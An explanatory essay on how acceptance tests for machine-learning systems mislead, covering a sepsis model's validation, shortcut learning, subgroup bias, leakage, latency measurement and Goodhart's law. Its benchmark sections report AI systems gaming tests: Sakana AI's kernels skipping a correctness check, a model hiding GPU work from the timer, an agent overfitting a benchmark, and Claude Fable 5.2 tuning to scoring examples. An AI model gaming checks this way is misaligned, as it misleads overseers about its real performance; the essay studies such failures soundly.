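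*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) examined Epic's original model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all patients.

Much of the gap came from the labels. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic counted cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated onset from when clinicians intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that test by picking out patients who doctors already suspect have sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was not the one that matters to patients.

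Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, and by August 2025 it was running in 731 hospitals. The company's own tests gave an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed the new version through 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems and found an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, so the score had held up in real use. The new version also beat the original at every site. But at a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

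The Michigan figures show how both results can be true. Of every 1,000 patients analysed there, about 41 developed sepsis. The model flagged about 25 of them, along with roughly 160 of the other 959. MetroHealth, in Cleveland, had the highest AUC of the health systems studied, but its alerts were not the most reliable because sepsis was rarest there. The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 points, so a hospital could not simply copy another's setting.

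Whether this counts as failure is debatable. The typical useful alert came between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before clinicians first acted on suspected sepsis, and that lead time may justify quick checks of healthy patients. But a hospital that chose the model on its AUC would not have known that most of the patients it flagged would not have sepsis.

Measured accuracy also depends on what counts as one case. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, evaluated the second version of the model in two ways on the same 31,951 hospitalisations. The usual method takes one score per stay, which is the highest from the eight hours before sepsis for patients who develop it and the highest from the whole stay for everyone else. This method gave an AUC of 0.86 and about 6 false alerts for every true one.

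The researchers also assessed the model every hour, starting two hours after admission. Each time, they took the patient's highest score from the past two hours and checked whether sepsis followed within the next eight. On this hourly count, the AUC was 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for every true one. Clinicians receive alerts one at a time, so the hourly count is closer to what they experience, though it depends on choices such as the eight-hour window. The study covers one hospital group and a version of the model that Epic had not adjusted to local patients. Wong and colleagues found a much smaller drop at four sites that had all adjusted their versions.

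### Shortcuts

To find 500 faulty boards at a fault rate of 2%, the factory has to inspect about 25,000. It would be quicker to photograph faulty boards already at the repair bench and sound ones on the line. But if the bench has a blue mat and the line has a grey belt, and the builder's training photographs come from the same two places, a system can learn to call boards on blue "faulty" and boards on grey "sound". It will get all 1,000 test photographs right. On the line, where every board lies on grey, it will call every board sound, which the repaired test was meant to rule out.

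A feature like the blue mat is called a shortcut, because it goes with the right answer in the data but has nothing to do with the property people care about. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several research groups assembled chest X-rays in much the same way as the factory, with infected patients from one source and uninfected patients from another. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) used the same methods to train models and find out what those models had learned. In one dataset, 408 positive images came from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 negative images came from a single American hospital. In the other, which the researchers expected to be less prone to shortcuts, both kinds came from the same region of Spain.

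DeGrave and colleagues measured an AUC above 0.99 for both sets of models on held-out images from the sources used in training. On images from the other dataset, the AUCs were 0.70 and 0.76, so about half of the advantage over guessing disappeared. Simpler models did no better.

The researchers then looked for the shortcuts. X-rays often carry a letter that marks the patient's left or right side, and its style differed between the sources. When the researchers pasted this letter from a positive image onto a negative one, the model's estimated odds of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about even. Of 1,000 random patches of the same size, only a few raised the odds by more.

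Testing a model at a new hospital reveals that it relies on a shortcut only if the shortcut stops working there. DeGrave and colleagues found that patients' positioning differed between positive and negative images in both datasets, so even the scores of 0.70 and 0.76 may partly reflect positioning. *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment* (2025), the plan for a study of prostate biopsies, identifies the scanner as a similar risk. If one clinic treats more severe cases and uses its own scanner, a model can learn to associate that scanner's look with severe disease, and it will seem more accurate than it is on validation images with the same pattern.

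More recent systems can still perform worse in new settings. *Web engine for tumor pathology image retrievals on massive scales* (2025) describes a system that predicts molecular features of tumours from microscope images, and treats an AUC above 0.8 as meaningful performance. The system reached that mark for six of ten genes on held-out images from the collection used in training, but for none on an independent collection. The paper attributes the drop to differences between the settings in which the images were produced. These need not involve a shortcut, but the held-out test did not reveal the drop.

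The best protection is to collect data that doesn't contain the shortcut. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every hospital in a study contribute both positive and negative images, and that clinicians help identify features that could mislead a model. The factory could take the boards from the repair bench back to the line and photograph them there.

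### Weak groups inside a good average

A system can also pass while failing often on a small group. If 50 of the 500 faulty boards are of a new design, a system that missed 16 of those and none of the others would pass with an overall miss rate of 3.2%, despite missing 32% of the faults on the new design. Carnegie Mellon University's *Model Testing beyond Accuracy*, a set of lecture slides, gives the example of a doorway sensor that never detects anyone under five feet tall. The sensor might have good average accuracy even though it would shut out the same people every time.

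British police forces have used a face-search system with this weakness to compare pictures of suspects with more than 19 million custody photographs. The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, acknowledged in late 2025 that the system was biased, after tests by the National Physical Laboratory, the country's measurement institute. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims* reports that searches wrongly returned a match 0.04% of the time for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rate was 0.4% for Black men and 9.9% for Black women. The laboratory found the bias "in a limited set of circumstances", but police run about 25,000 searches a month.

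The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that nobody had told it about the bias, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and the police. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces successfully lobbied to keep the system as it was, complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects.

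Age made a similar difference to the sepsis model's accuracy. Tuttle and colleagues found that it caught 62% of cases overall but only 35% among patients under 34, although that group had just 54 cases. Among patients over 69, it wrongly flagged nearly a third of those without sepsis, compared with fewer than 1 in 100 in the youngest group.

The remedy is to give each important group its own pass mark. *The ML Test Score*, a 2017 checklist by Breck, Cai and colleagues at Google, suggests setting each group a fixed ceiling on errors, such as 5%, and a limit on how much worse a new version may be than the last. It warns that overall accuracy can rise by 1% while accuracy for one country falls by 50%.

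Setting a separate pass mark for each group takes more data. Even a perfect score on 50 faulty boards of the new design would not show that the system misses fewer than 5% of them, because a system that misses exactly 5% gets all 50 right about 8% of the time. The factory would need at least 59 boards to bring that chance below 5%. Many separate marks also make it easy to reject a good system by chance. If a system has a 95% chance of passing each of 20 independent marks, it has only about a 36% chance of passing them all. The factory therefore has to think of the possible groups in advance and choose the ones that matter most to it.

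### Test items that leak into training

A held-out test loses its value if the training data include copies of its photographs, because a system can memorise the answers. If a system misses 5% of faulty boards in general but has memorised 200 of the 500 faulty test boards from its training data, it will miss about 15 of the remaining 300. Its chance of staying within the limit of 16 misses rises from under 4% to about two in three.

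Exact copies are easy to find. Yan, in *How to Test Machine Learning Code and Systems* (2020), joins the training and test data, removes duplicate rows, and checks that the number of rows has not changed. This check would miss near-copies, which are harder to find. Two photographs of the same board taken a second apart differ in almost every pixel value, but a system that has learned one will probably recognise the other.

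*The evaluation crisis in artificial intelligence‐driven computational biology* (2026) calls this the "doppelgänger problem". Its example is a model that predicted lung cancer mutations from tissue images. The first results were highly promising, but later analyses suggested that the model may have relied on misleading features of the data or even on samples that appeared in both the training and test sets. The usual precaution is to split the data by source instead of by image. DeGrave and colleagues kept all of each patient's X-rays on the same side of the split, and the factory can do the same with all photographs of one board.

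### Testing particular abilities

A more thorough accuracy test would check separately for each ability a good system should have. CheckList, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2020, is a well-known method of doing this for language systems. Carnegie Mellon's slides illustrate it with programs that judge whether text is positive or negative. Testers list the abilities the program needs, such as understanding negation, coping with typing errors and ignoring people's names, and build a set of examples for each.

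Testers can produce many examples from one template. "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}" generates sentences such as "I didn't enjoy the meal", all of which should count as negative. They can also alter existing examples in ways that should have a predictable effect. If f is the system, g is the change to the input and h is the change that should follow in the output, the test checks that

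$$f(g(x)) = h(f(x)).$$

When g replaces one person's name with another, h leaves the verdict unchanged, and when g turns "is" into "is not", h reverses it. Nobody has to label the altered examples, so these tests take little work to build.

The factory could photograph the same boards on the blue mat and on the grey belt and require the same verdict on both, which would expose the system that had learned the background. A program that calls every board sound would also pass this test, so the factory could then remove a component from a sound board and require the verdict to change. DeGrave and colleagues modelled their marker swap on this method. They knew what to swap only because they had first used other techniques to see which parts of the images affected the models. Similarly, the factory would test for the mat only if someone had thought that the background might matter.

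Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues, in *Capabilities for Better ML Engineering*, propose using such abilities as a "soft" specification. Since a trained model will always make some mistakes, they measure how often it fails on each ability. In one of their scenarios, which resembles the factory's position, a quality team has to judge an outside contractor's fraud detector without a detailed specification, and reuses the abilities it had listed for earlier models. The researchers also trained 100 text classifiers with similar accuracy to see whether results on particular abilities correlate with performance on unfamiliar data. They regard the findings as promising but preliminary.

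Acceptance tests need checking too. Yan's example tests a model that predicts which passengers survived the sinking of the Titanic. The model has to exceed 82% accuracy. Its predicted chance of survival should stay the same when a passenger's name or ticket number changes, and should fall when the passenger's sex changes from female to male or their class from first to third. But the published code writes the new ticket number to a field called "ticket", while the original is in "Ticket". The original number therefore stays in place, and the check can pass even for a model that depends on it. To catch such mistakes, Hendrickson wants teams to see a new test fail before they trust it. Running this one on a model built to rely on ticket numbers would have revealed the mistake.

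## Latency tests: how they are built and how they are met without the property

The factory's other test requires the system to answer 99 of 100 requests within 100 milliseconds, at 50 requests a second. Testing speed doesn't require labels from inspectors, as testing accuracy does, but the draft leaves out three details, any of which can decide whether a system passes: when the clock starts and stops, how the requests are spaced and which computer the system runs on.

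### What to time, and under what conditions

A latency test should measure the time from when the camera photographs a board until the verdict reaches the machine that removes faulty boards, because the board has to wait that long. A builder might prefer to time only the model. If the limit is 100 milliseconds and the model takes 35, it passes that test, but if sending the picture over the network and shrinking it take another 80, the verdict arrives 15 milliseconds late.

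The spacing of the requests matters as much as their number. Suppose the system takes 18 milliseconds per picture and handles one picture at a time. If pictures arrive exactly 20 milliseconds apart, none of them has to wait, and every answer takes 18 milliseconds. If they arrive at random moments, still averaging 50 a second, some arrive while the system is busy and have to queue. A standard result from queueing theory gives the average wait as

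$$\frac{\rho s}{2(1-\rho)},$$

where s is the time per picture and ρ is the share of the time that the system is busy. Here s is 18 milliseconds and ρ is 0.9, so the average wait is 81 milliseconds and the average answer takes 99. More than a third of the answers miss the limit. Pictures from one camera over a steady belt arrive evenly, but several cameras that share a computer can all send pictures at once, and the test should copy whichever pattern the factory has.

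The test should also run on the computer the factory will install, alongside the other software that will run there. Testers commonly leave out the first requests after a restart, which are usually slow because the computer is still loading the model into memory. Leaving them out is reasonable for a system that runs for weeks. But if the factory restarts the system at every shift change, the first boards of each shift have to wait, and the test should count them.

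### Why the average misleads

Suppose 1.5% of requests take 400 milliseconds, perhaps because another program is using the disk, and the rest take 35. The average is

$$0.015 \times 400 + 0.985 \times 35 \approx 40 \text{ milliseconds},$$

which is comfortably within the limit. The 99th percentile is 400 milliseconds, because more than one request in 100 takes that long. At 50 requests a second, about 45 boards a minute would get a late answer.

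Reporting the standard deviation does not help much, because response times have a long tail of rare, very slow cases. *How NOT to measure Latency* (Tene, 2015) gives the example of a system with an average response time of 0.06 milliseconds and a standard deviation of 0.21 milliseconds. If response times followed a bell curve, 99.999% of them would be below roughly one millisecond, about 4.5 standard deviations above the average. The measured 99.999th percentile was 38.66 milliseconds, about 184 standard deviations above the average. Testers therefore have to measure the tail directly.

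The 99th-percentile limit also has a gap, because it doesn't restrict how late the slowest 1% of answers can be. The draft allows 30 late answers a minute, and each could be late by a millisecond or an hour. A factory that never wants to delay the line also needs a maximum latency, or a rule for what to do with a board whose answer has not arrived.

### How many requests the test needs

The draft, read literally, could mean a single run of 100 requests, of which at most one may be late. A system that is late on 2% of requests, twice what the factory allows, would pass such a run about 40% of the time.

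The simplest stricter test allows no late answers at all. If a system meets the limit exactly 99% of the time, and requests are independent, its chance of answering n in a row on time is 0.99 to the power n. The factory wants this chance to be 5% or less, which requires

$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1.$$

If 299 requests in a row meet the limit, we can be 95% confident that at least 99% of all requests meet it. But a good system will often fail this test. One that is late on only 0.5% of requests would pass less than a quarter of the time.

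A longer run that allows some late answers is fairer to the builder. One minute at 50 requests a second gives 3,000 requests. If the factory allows up to 20 late answers, a system that is late 1% of the time has less than a 5% chance of passing, while one that is late 0.5% of the time has more than a 90% chance. The factory has little reason to use the shorter test, since timing needs no labels and the extra requests take less than a minute.

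These calculations assume that slow answers are scattered at random, but in practice they tend to cluster. A one-second pause can delay 50 requests, and a one-minute run may miss a pause that happens every ten minutes. Several runs at different times of day therefore give the factory more information than one run with the same total number of requests.

Similar arithmetic lies behind the public benchmark MLPerf Inference, on which companies compare how fast their computers run trained models. To estimate a percentile p to within a margin m with 99% confidence, a tester needs about

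$$n = \frac{2.576^2\, p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

requests. MLPerf's 2019 rules used a margin of 0.05 percentage points for the 99th percentile, which gives 262,742, and rounded this up to 270,336. The 90th percentile, with a margin of half a point, needed only about 24,000.

Sending that many requests is practical for image models but not for language models that write thousands of words per answer. The current interactive test for DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, requires at least 4,388 requests. The same formula gives a margin of about 0.39 points, nearly eight times as wide.

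### Coordinated omission

A test can also leave out most of the slow requests without anyone noticing. Many testing programs send a request, wait for the reply, record how long it took and then send the next one. Suppose the inspection system normally replies in 10 milliseconds but freezes once for two seconds during a one-minute test. The testing program is supposed to send 50 requests a second, but it sends none during the freeze because it is waiting for a reply. It records about 2,900 fast replies and one slow one, so the 99th percentile is 10 milliseconds and the system passes.

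On the line, about 100 pictures would still have arrived during those two seconds, and at least 95 of them would have waited more than 100 milliseconds. That is more than 3% of the minute's 3,000 requests, so the system should fail the test. Its true 99th-percentile latency was at least 1.4 seconds.

Tene calls this accidental effect "coordinated omission". The testing program slows down when the system does, so it takes the fewest measurements when delays are longest. Red Hat, a software company, explains the problem with a call centre that wants customers to be able to order faster. If the centre times each call from when a clerk picks up, it leaves out the time callers spend on hold.

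The remedy is to set the sending times in advance and time each answer from when its request was due, even if earlier answers have not arrived. MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* describes an older MLPerf test that sent requests at fixed intervals. If the system was still busy when the next request was due, the test dropped that request and counted it as late.

MLPerf's "single-stream" test waits for each reply before sending the next request. This suits a phone app whose only user cannot ask for anything else until the app responds, but not a circuit-board line, which has no such user.

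### Speed bought with errors

A builder can nearly always make a system faster by letting it make more mistakes. One way is to use a smaller model, which needs fewer calculations. Another is to store the model's numbers less precisely, for example in 8 bits instead of 32, which makes the calculations quicker and changes some of the answers. Both methods are legitimate, and the loss of accuracy may be tiny. But if the factory tests speed on one day and accuracy on another, the builder could use a fast version for the first test and an accurate one for the second, and the factory might never receive a system that is both fast and accurate.

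The same can happen inside a single system. Suppose the builder adds a rule that the system must reply "sound" whenever it has not finished within 95 milliseconds. The system then always passes the latency test. Its accuracy test result doesn't change, because that test has no time limit and the rule never comes into play. If 1.5% of requests reach the cut-off on the line, the system passes 1.5% of faulty boards before it has finished examining them. That adds about three shipped faults per 10,000 boards to the six or so that a system barely passing the repaired accuracy test would already miss.

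The same rule would be good engineering if the system sent boards it hadn't finished checking to an inspector. The inspector would check about 150 boards in 10,000, and the line would keep moving. The factory can tell the two designs apart by measuring the accuracy of the answers returned at full load during the timed run.

MLPerf's rules have to address this problem for dozens of competing companies. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*, entries in the "closed" division, which compares computers and software, must use the same model as the reference version. The "open" division allows a different model or further training. Companies in the closed division can still rewrite the software and use less precise numbers, so they must also meet a minimum accuracy. For DeepSeek-R1, MLCommons sets this at 99% of the accuracy of a reference version that itself uses 8-bit numbers.

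A floor of 99% of the reference model's score can allow a noticeable rise in errors. If the factory's reference model catches 97% of faulty boards, 99% of that is about 96%, so missed faults could rise from 3% to nearly 4%, and about a third more faulty boards would ship. A relative floor is suitable for comparing computers that run the same model, but the factory still needs its own limit on missed faults.

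### MLPerf's current limits and checks

The 2026 version of MLPerf applies latency limits to several large language models, including DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. These models write their answers in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and people often start reading before the answer is complete. The test therefore measures the time until the first token and the average time per token after that. MLCommons (2026), the industry group that runs the benchmark, sets these limits at the 99th percentile.

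| Model and type of use | First token | Each later token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B, server | 3 seconds | 80 milliseconds |
| GPT-OSS 120B, interactive | 2 seconds | 15 milliseconds |
| DeepSeek-R1, server | 2 seconds | 80 milliseconds |
| DeepSeek-R1, interactive | 1.5 seconds | 15 milliseconds |

A system can meet these limits and still take a long time to finish. In the speed test for GPT-OSS, the system summarises medical articles, and the summaries average 1,250 tokens. A summary of that length takes about 100 seconds to write at the server limit of 80 milliseconds a token, and about 19 seconds at 15 milliseconds. The server limit may be fine for someone who reads along, but not for a program that needs the whole summary before it can continue.

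This is also the first version in which MLPerf measures speed and accuracy on different data. The speed test uses the summaries, with the model set to low reasoning effort. The accuracy test uses hard questions, with the effort set to high, and requires scores of at least 82.92% in mathematics, 74.95% in science and 84.68% in programming. With separate data, the organisers can choose the best material for each test, but a submitter could also run an accurate system in one test and a faster, less accurate one in the other.

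MLCommons added two checks to prevent this. The first tests the system on the science questions while it runs in the mode used for the speed test. The organisers chose only this one of the three question sets because running all three would take too many resources. The second compares the average length of the summaries with that of the reference version's and allows a difference of up to 10%, since a model that writes shorter answers has less work to do. Neither check measures the quality of the summaries, so a company's system could in principle write worse ones and still pass.

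In the interactive DeepSeek-R1 test, companies may use speculative decoding, in which a small helper predicts the next few tokens and the main model checks them. They must all use the official helper with the same settings, and may not retrain it or interfere with how often the main model accepts its predictions. A helper trained on the test questions would predict unusually well on them, but the extra speed would not carry over to other questions.

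More general bans go back to the 2019 rules. A system may not detect that it is running the benchmark and behave differently, and it may not contain information about the test inputs. The rules also forbid storing answers for reuse. According to MLCommons' *MLPerf Inference*, a summary of the 2024 tests, the image test sends at least 270,336 requests but may draw them from as few as 1,024 pictures. At those minimums, each picture comes up about 264 times. Without the ban, a system could store its answers and examine a picture for only about 0.4% of the requests.

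A program makes the first decision about whether each run is valid. In a log published by AMD, the program checks that the run met the latency limits, lasted long enough and included enough requests, then reports "VALID". MLCommons can still change or withdraw a result after publication.

### How a fast result can be hollow

Storing answers is one of several ways a program can pass a speed test without being fast in use. Its builder can also do much of the work before the clock starts. The program can be fast only for the picture sizes in the test, or it can report that it has finished while the computer is still calculating. In each case, the measured time is not the time users will wait, even if the clock is accurate.

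Computer makers were fitting their products to speed tests long before machine learning became common. SPEC, a non-profit, publishes sets of ordinary programs for comparing processors. The results depend partly on the compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for the processor. Luu recalls in *The benchmarkpocalypse* that Sun, a workstation maker, found a compiler change that made one program in SPEC's 2000 set run 12 times faster. The overall score was the geometric mean of the results for 14 programs, so that change alone would have raised it by about 19%.

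In a similar case that came to light in February 2024, SPEC ruled that an Intel compiler had used "a priori knowledge" to speed up one program in SPEC's 2017 set, an XML document converter. SPEC attached a notice to each affected result. ServeTheHome's *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization* (2024) gave the first count, and TechRadar's *SPEC invalidates thousands of benchmark results* later put the number above 2,600. The program did run faster, and nothing in SPEC's notice suggests that its output was wrong. SPEC objected because the improvement relied on knowledge of that particular program, so buyers could not expect the same improvement in their own programs.

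Luu says that skilled engineers used to spend a lot of time looking for such tricks, and that AI agents have made them easy to find. To show this, Luu had an agent spend a month improving a program that searches text for patterns. Luu told the agent not to fit the program to the benchmark, but gave it almost no supervision. The program ended up 1.4 times as fast as a leading competitor on a fairly broad public benchmark. On a second benchmark that the agent had not used, it was 10 times slower in the cases that finished, and Luu gave up waiting for some of the others. After Luu told the agent that a held-out benchmark would also count, the program improved on that benchmark, but not enough to be worth using instead of the competitor.

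Programs for graphics chips (GPUs) are especially easy to time incorrectly. In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced a system that wrote GPU programs, called kernels, and reported that many ran 10 to 100 times faster than standard code. Other programmers tried one and found it about three times slower. Sakana AI then acknowledged that its system had exploited a memory-handling flaw in the evaluation code, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check.

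Another latency test failed that year because its timing code missed some of the GPU's work. A GPU can work through several queues of instructions at once, called streams, while the main program carries on without waiting for it. The company DeepReinforce was training a model to write fast kernels for the 250 problems in the KernelBench benchmark, whose code timed only the main stream. The model learned to put work on other streams, so the clock stopped before the GPU had finished. This affected 82 of the 250 kernels and produced an apparent average speed-up of 18 times. DeepReinforce fixed the problem by making the timing code wait for every stream.

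More capable models still do similar things. One task in Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that AI agents carry out by typing commands, is to speed up a function that compares networks of connected points. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used this task, which had known scoring flaws, to test Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's leading public model. It set a higher target than usual so that the model could not reach it easily. The model did an unusual amount of work outside the timed function and tuned its code to the examples used for scoring.

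peralice counts this as cheating, but describes the findings as very tentative after only a couple of days' work. A single task with a raised target says little about how often the model would do this elsewhere. It does show that the model could find two of the usual ways around a speed test without anyone pointing them out. Terminal-Bench's maintainers expect to find more such flaws. Under the rules for version 4.0, Terminal-Bench marks the existing attempts again whenever a correction to the scoring removes one.

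### Where legitimate tuning ends

Tuning a system for a particular kind of work is not cheating in itself, because nobody can make a system fast without some idea of what it will be used for. Red Hat describes cutting the time to the first token from 3.4 seconds to 2.1 for an MLPerf entry with a 3-second limit. Its engineers also shared requests more evenly among several copies of the model. They did this for the test, but a company with many users would benefit from the same change.

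SPEC's rules allow an improvement only if it helps a class of programs larger than the benchmark itself. A compiler may record how a program behaves on a sample task and use that information to compile it again, as long as the sample is not the task that SPEC times. SPEC also publishes two kinds of score. For "base" scores, a company must use the same compiler settings for all programs in the same language, but for "peak" scores it may choose settings for each program. A buyer can compare the two to judge how much of the speed depends on individual tuning.

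A customer with only one kind of work has less reason to care whether an improvement applies widely. In *There's no reason for software to be slow anymore*, Luu reuses the text-search program from the earlier experiment as a tool for one person's searches. The program did well on long searches, which matter much more to Luu than short ones, so it made sense to use that strength and accept that short searches might become slower. AI has made this kind of work cheap enough for people to have software fitted to their own needs, which only the largest users could once afford.

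By that standard, the factory should welcome a system tuned to its camera's picture size, because the camera will photograph every board at that size. Storing answers would not help the factory, since no two photographs are identical, but it is reasonable for a search engine that gets the same question thousands of times a day.

Work done in advance is also acceptable if the system can use it many times. If preparation takes time P, and the system then answers N requests in time t each, the real time per request is

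$$t + \frac{P}{N}.$$

Loading the model might take 30 seconds at the start of an eight-hour shift. Spread over 1.44 million requests, that adds about 0.02 milliseconds to each, so the test can leave out the loading time and measure only what happens once the line is running. But if the builder spends 30 seconds preparing each test photograph before the clock starts, that work serves only one request (N = 1), and the line would have to wait 30 seconds for every board.

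If the factory buys a camera that takes larger pictures after it has accepted the system, a system tuned to the old size may become too slow without any change to its code. The contract should therefore state which picture sizes the latency limit covers, and the factory should rerun the test before it installs the new camera.

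## Why working toward a test weakens it as evidence

Suppose the factory collects 100 candidate inspection systems, and 10 of them are good, meaning they let few faulty boards reach customers. The acceptance test passes 90% of good systems and 10% of bad ones. So 9 of the 10 good systems and 9 of the 90 bad ones pass, and a system that passes has a 50% chance of being good.

Now suppose the builders start working toward the test. They produce no more good systems than before, but half of their bad ones now pass. That makes 45 false passes, from systems that lack the property, and the same 9 deserved ones. A passing system now has a 9 in 54 chance of being good, or about 17%. The test is the same and good systems pass as often as before, so a pass is weaker evidence only because bad systems pass more often.

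Bayes' rule gives the general relation. If A means that a system has the property and T means that it passes, then

$$\frac{P(A \mid T)}{P(\text{not } A \mid T)} = \frac{P(T \mid A)}{P(T \mid \text{not } A)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(\text{not } A)}.$$

The last fraction is the odds that a system is good before anyone tests it, here 1 to 9. The fraction before it is how many times more often good systems pass than bad ones. At first this ratio is 9, so a pass turns odds of 1 to 9 into even odds. After the builders work toward the test, the ratio is 1.8, and a pass gives odds of only 1 to 5. A low starting share of good systems lowers the final odds just as much as a weak test does. If 1% of systems are good, and good ones pass twice as often as bad ones, a pass raises the chance that a system is good to only 2%.

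### Selecting with a test and building against it

How far the ratio falls depends on how people use the test. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, uses the same figures. In its example, a developer has a list of ideas for training an "aligned" AI system, one that pursues the aims people intended. One idea in ten works, and 90% of aligned systems and 10% of misaligned ones pass the developer's test.

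The developer could train a system from a random idea on the list, test it at the end, throw it away if it fails, and try another idea. Each attempt has an 18% chance of producing a system that passes and a 9% chance of producing one that passes and is aligned. Earlier failures don't change these chances, so the first system to pass is aligned with probability 0.09/0.18, or 50%. Getting a system that passes takes between five and six attempts on average.

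The developer could instead include the test in training and penalise the system whenever it fails. The post assumes that the test is easy to get around, so a tiny change would make a failing misaligned system pass. Training will then probably make that change and leave the system misaligned. Nearly every system passes, and the chance that a passing system is aligned returns to about 10%, the same as without the test.

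The post illustrates the difference with two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Alice asks passers-by to translate "I want a million pounds", and the first to succeed probably speaks French. Bob puts up a poster announcing the question and the prize, so the first person to read it looks up the translation. Likewise, the factory learns more from a pass if it tests systems by several builders who have never seen its photographs than if it sends one builder the results after every attempt.

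The 50% figure holds only if the candidates are independent of one another and of the test. The post acknowledges that real teams don't quite meet this condition, because they use the scores of earlier versions to decide what to try next. It places ordinary practice between random search and training on the test, probably nearer to random search.

A commenter on the post questions whether the candidates are independent, because either the problem is easy and many ideas work, or it is hard and almost none do. Suppose all the factory's candidates use the same training method, which has an even chance of suiting circuit boards. If it does, 20% of the systems are good; otherwise, none are. On average, 10% of systems are still good, and the first system still has a 50% chance of being good if it passes. But if nine systems fail and the tenth passes, the failures suggest that the method is unsuitable,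 and the tenth system has only about a 21% chance of being good.

Another objection is that training on a test may also produce more good systems. *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post, points out that both factors in Bayes' rule can change. If the builders' work raises the false-pass rate to 50% but also raises the share of good systems from 10% to 50%, a system that passes has a 64% chance of being good. This is higher than before, as it would be for any share above about 36%. The reply rejects any general rule for or against training on a test, and notes that some tests become worse than useless. For example, a test that rewards an AI system for admitting few mistakes could favour systems that lie about them.

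The reply adds that a developer whose training runs cost billions can't throw away five of them, and may have to accept the first system whether it passes or not. In that case, improving the odds of a good system matters more than protecting the test. The two posts agree on the arithmetic but disagree about what training usually does to the share of good systems. The developer would have to find that out by some means other than the test.

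### Four ways for a score and a property to separate

Bayes' rule doesn't explain why bad systems start to pass, but *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that can, and they often occur together. In each, people use a measure M to pursue a goal G, and M stops being a reliable guide to G.

In the "regressional" kind, the measure is the goal plus random error. Choosing a high score then also means choosing a large error in the system's favour. Suppose half the variation in the candidates' scores comes from real differences and half from which boards were in the sample. A system that scores two points above average is then, on average, only one point better than the average candidate. It is still the best choice, but the factory should expect it to do worse on the line than in the test. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this kind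 unavoidable with any inexact measure.

The "extremal" kind occurs when very high scores come from situations unlike those in which people first observed the relation. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that underestimates any wind stronger than it was designed for. The first systems the factory tries all score below 95% on the draft accuracy test. Among these, a higher score may well go with fewer missed faults, because weak systems make every kind of mistake. At higher scores, that relation can fail. A system that catches 18 of the 20 faulty boards and raises 40 false alarms scores 958 out of 1,000. Another that reports only the most obvious faults, catching 5 and raising 1 false alarm, scores 984. The higher-scoring system would ship about 150 faulty boards in every 10,000, against 20 for the other.

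In the "causal" kind, the people using the measure change something that affects it, which breaks its link to the goal. Suppose test scores are higher and fewer faulty boards ship in weeks when the camera lens is clean. A manager who has noticed only that sharp photographs go with good results tells staff to clean the lens before they photograph the test boards. Scores rise, but the lens stays dirty during ordinary shifts, and the factory ships as many faulty boards as before. This can happen even to people who understand the relation perfectly. A company that uses a map of wind speeds to choose sites for windmills may build so many that they slow the wind.

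The "adversarial" kind requires someone whose goals differ from those of the people who set the measure. In the usual example, the British authorities in colonial India supposedly paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. The factory's builder wants to be paid, while the factory wants few faulty boards shipped. If the builder finds out that the faulty test boards were all photographed on a blue mat, it can train a system to look for blue. A training program might pick up the mat by itself, but a builder who profits from passing the test without detecting faults has a reason to look for another way to do so after the factory removes the mat.

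The regressional, extremal and causal kinds can occur even when everyone wants the intended property. The adversarial kind doesn't require dishonesty either, since the builder may believe it is delivering what the contract requires. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) treats the gap between the measure and the intended property as a fault of the measure, regardless of the optimiser's intentions. A factory therefore still needs to check whether its test is a good measure, even if it trusts its builder.

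### Is this just overfitting?

Machine-learning developers already know a similar-looking problem called overfitting, in which a model learns peculiarities of its training examples that don't hold for new ones. One commenter on the online essay *Tests make creating AI hard* claims that overfitting and Goodhart's law are the same thing. Another replies that overfitting resembles only one of the mechanisms behind the law, because the standard examples also include adversaries who set out to break the measure.

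The circuit-board example supports the reply. Developers can reduce overfitting with more data, but a program that labels every board sound would score about 98% on the draft test even with a million photographs. More photographs also wouldn't stop staff from cleaning the lens only for the test. More photographs would help with the regressional kind, because chance matters less in a large sample.

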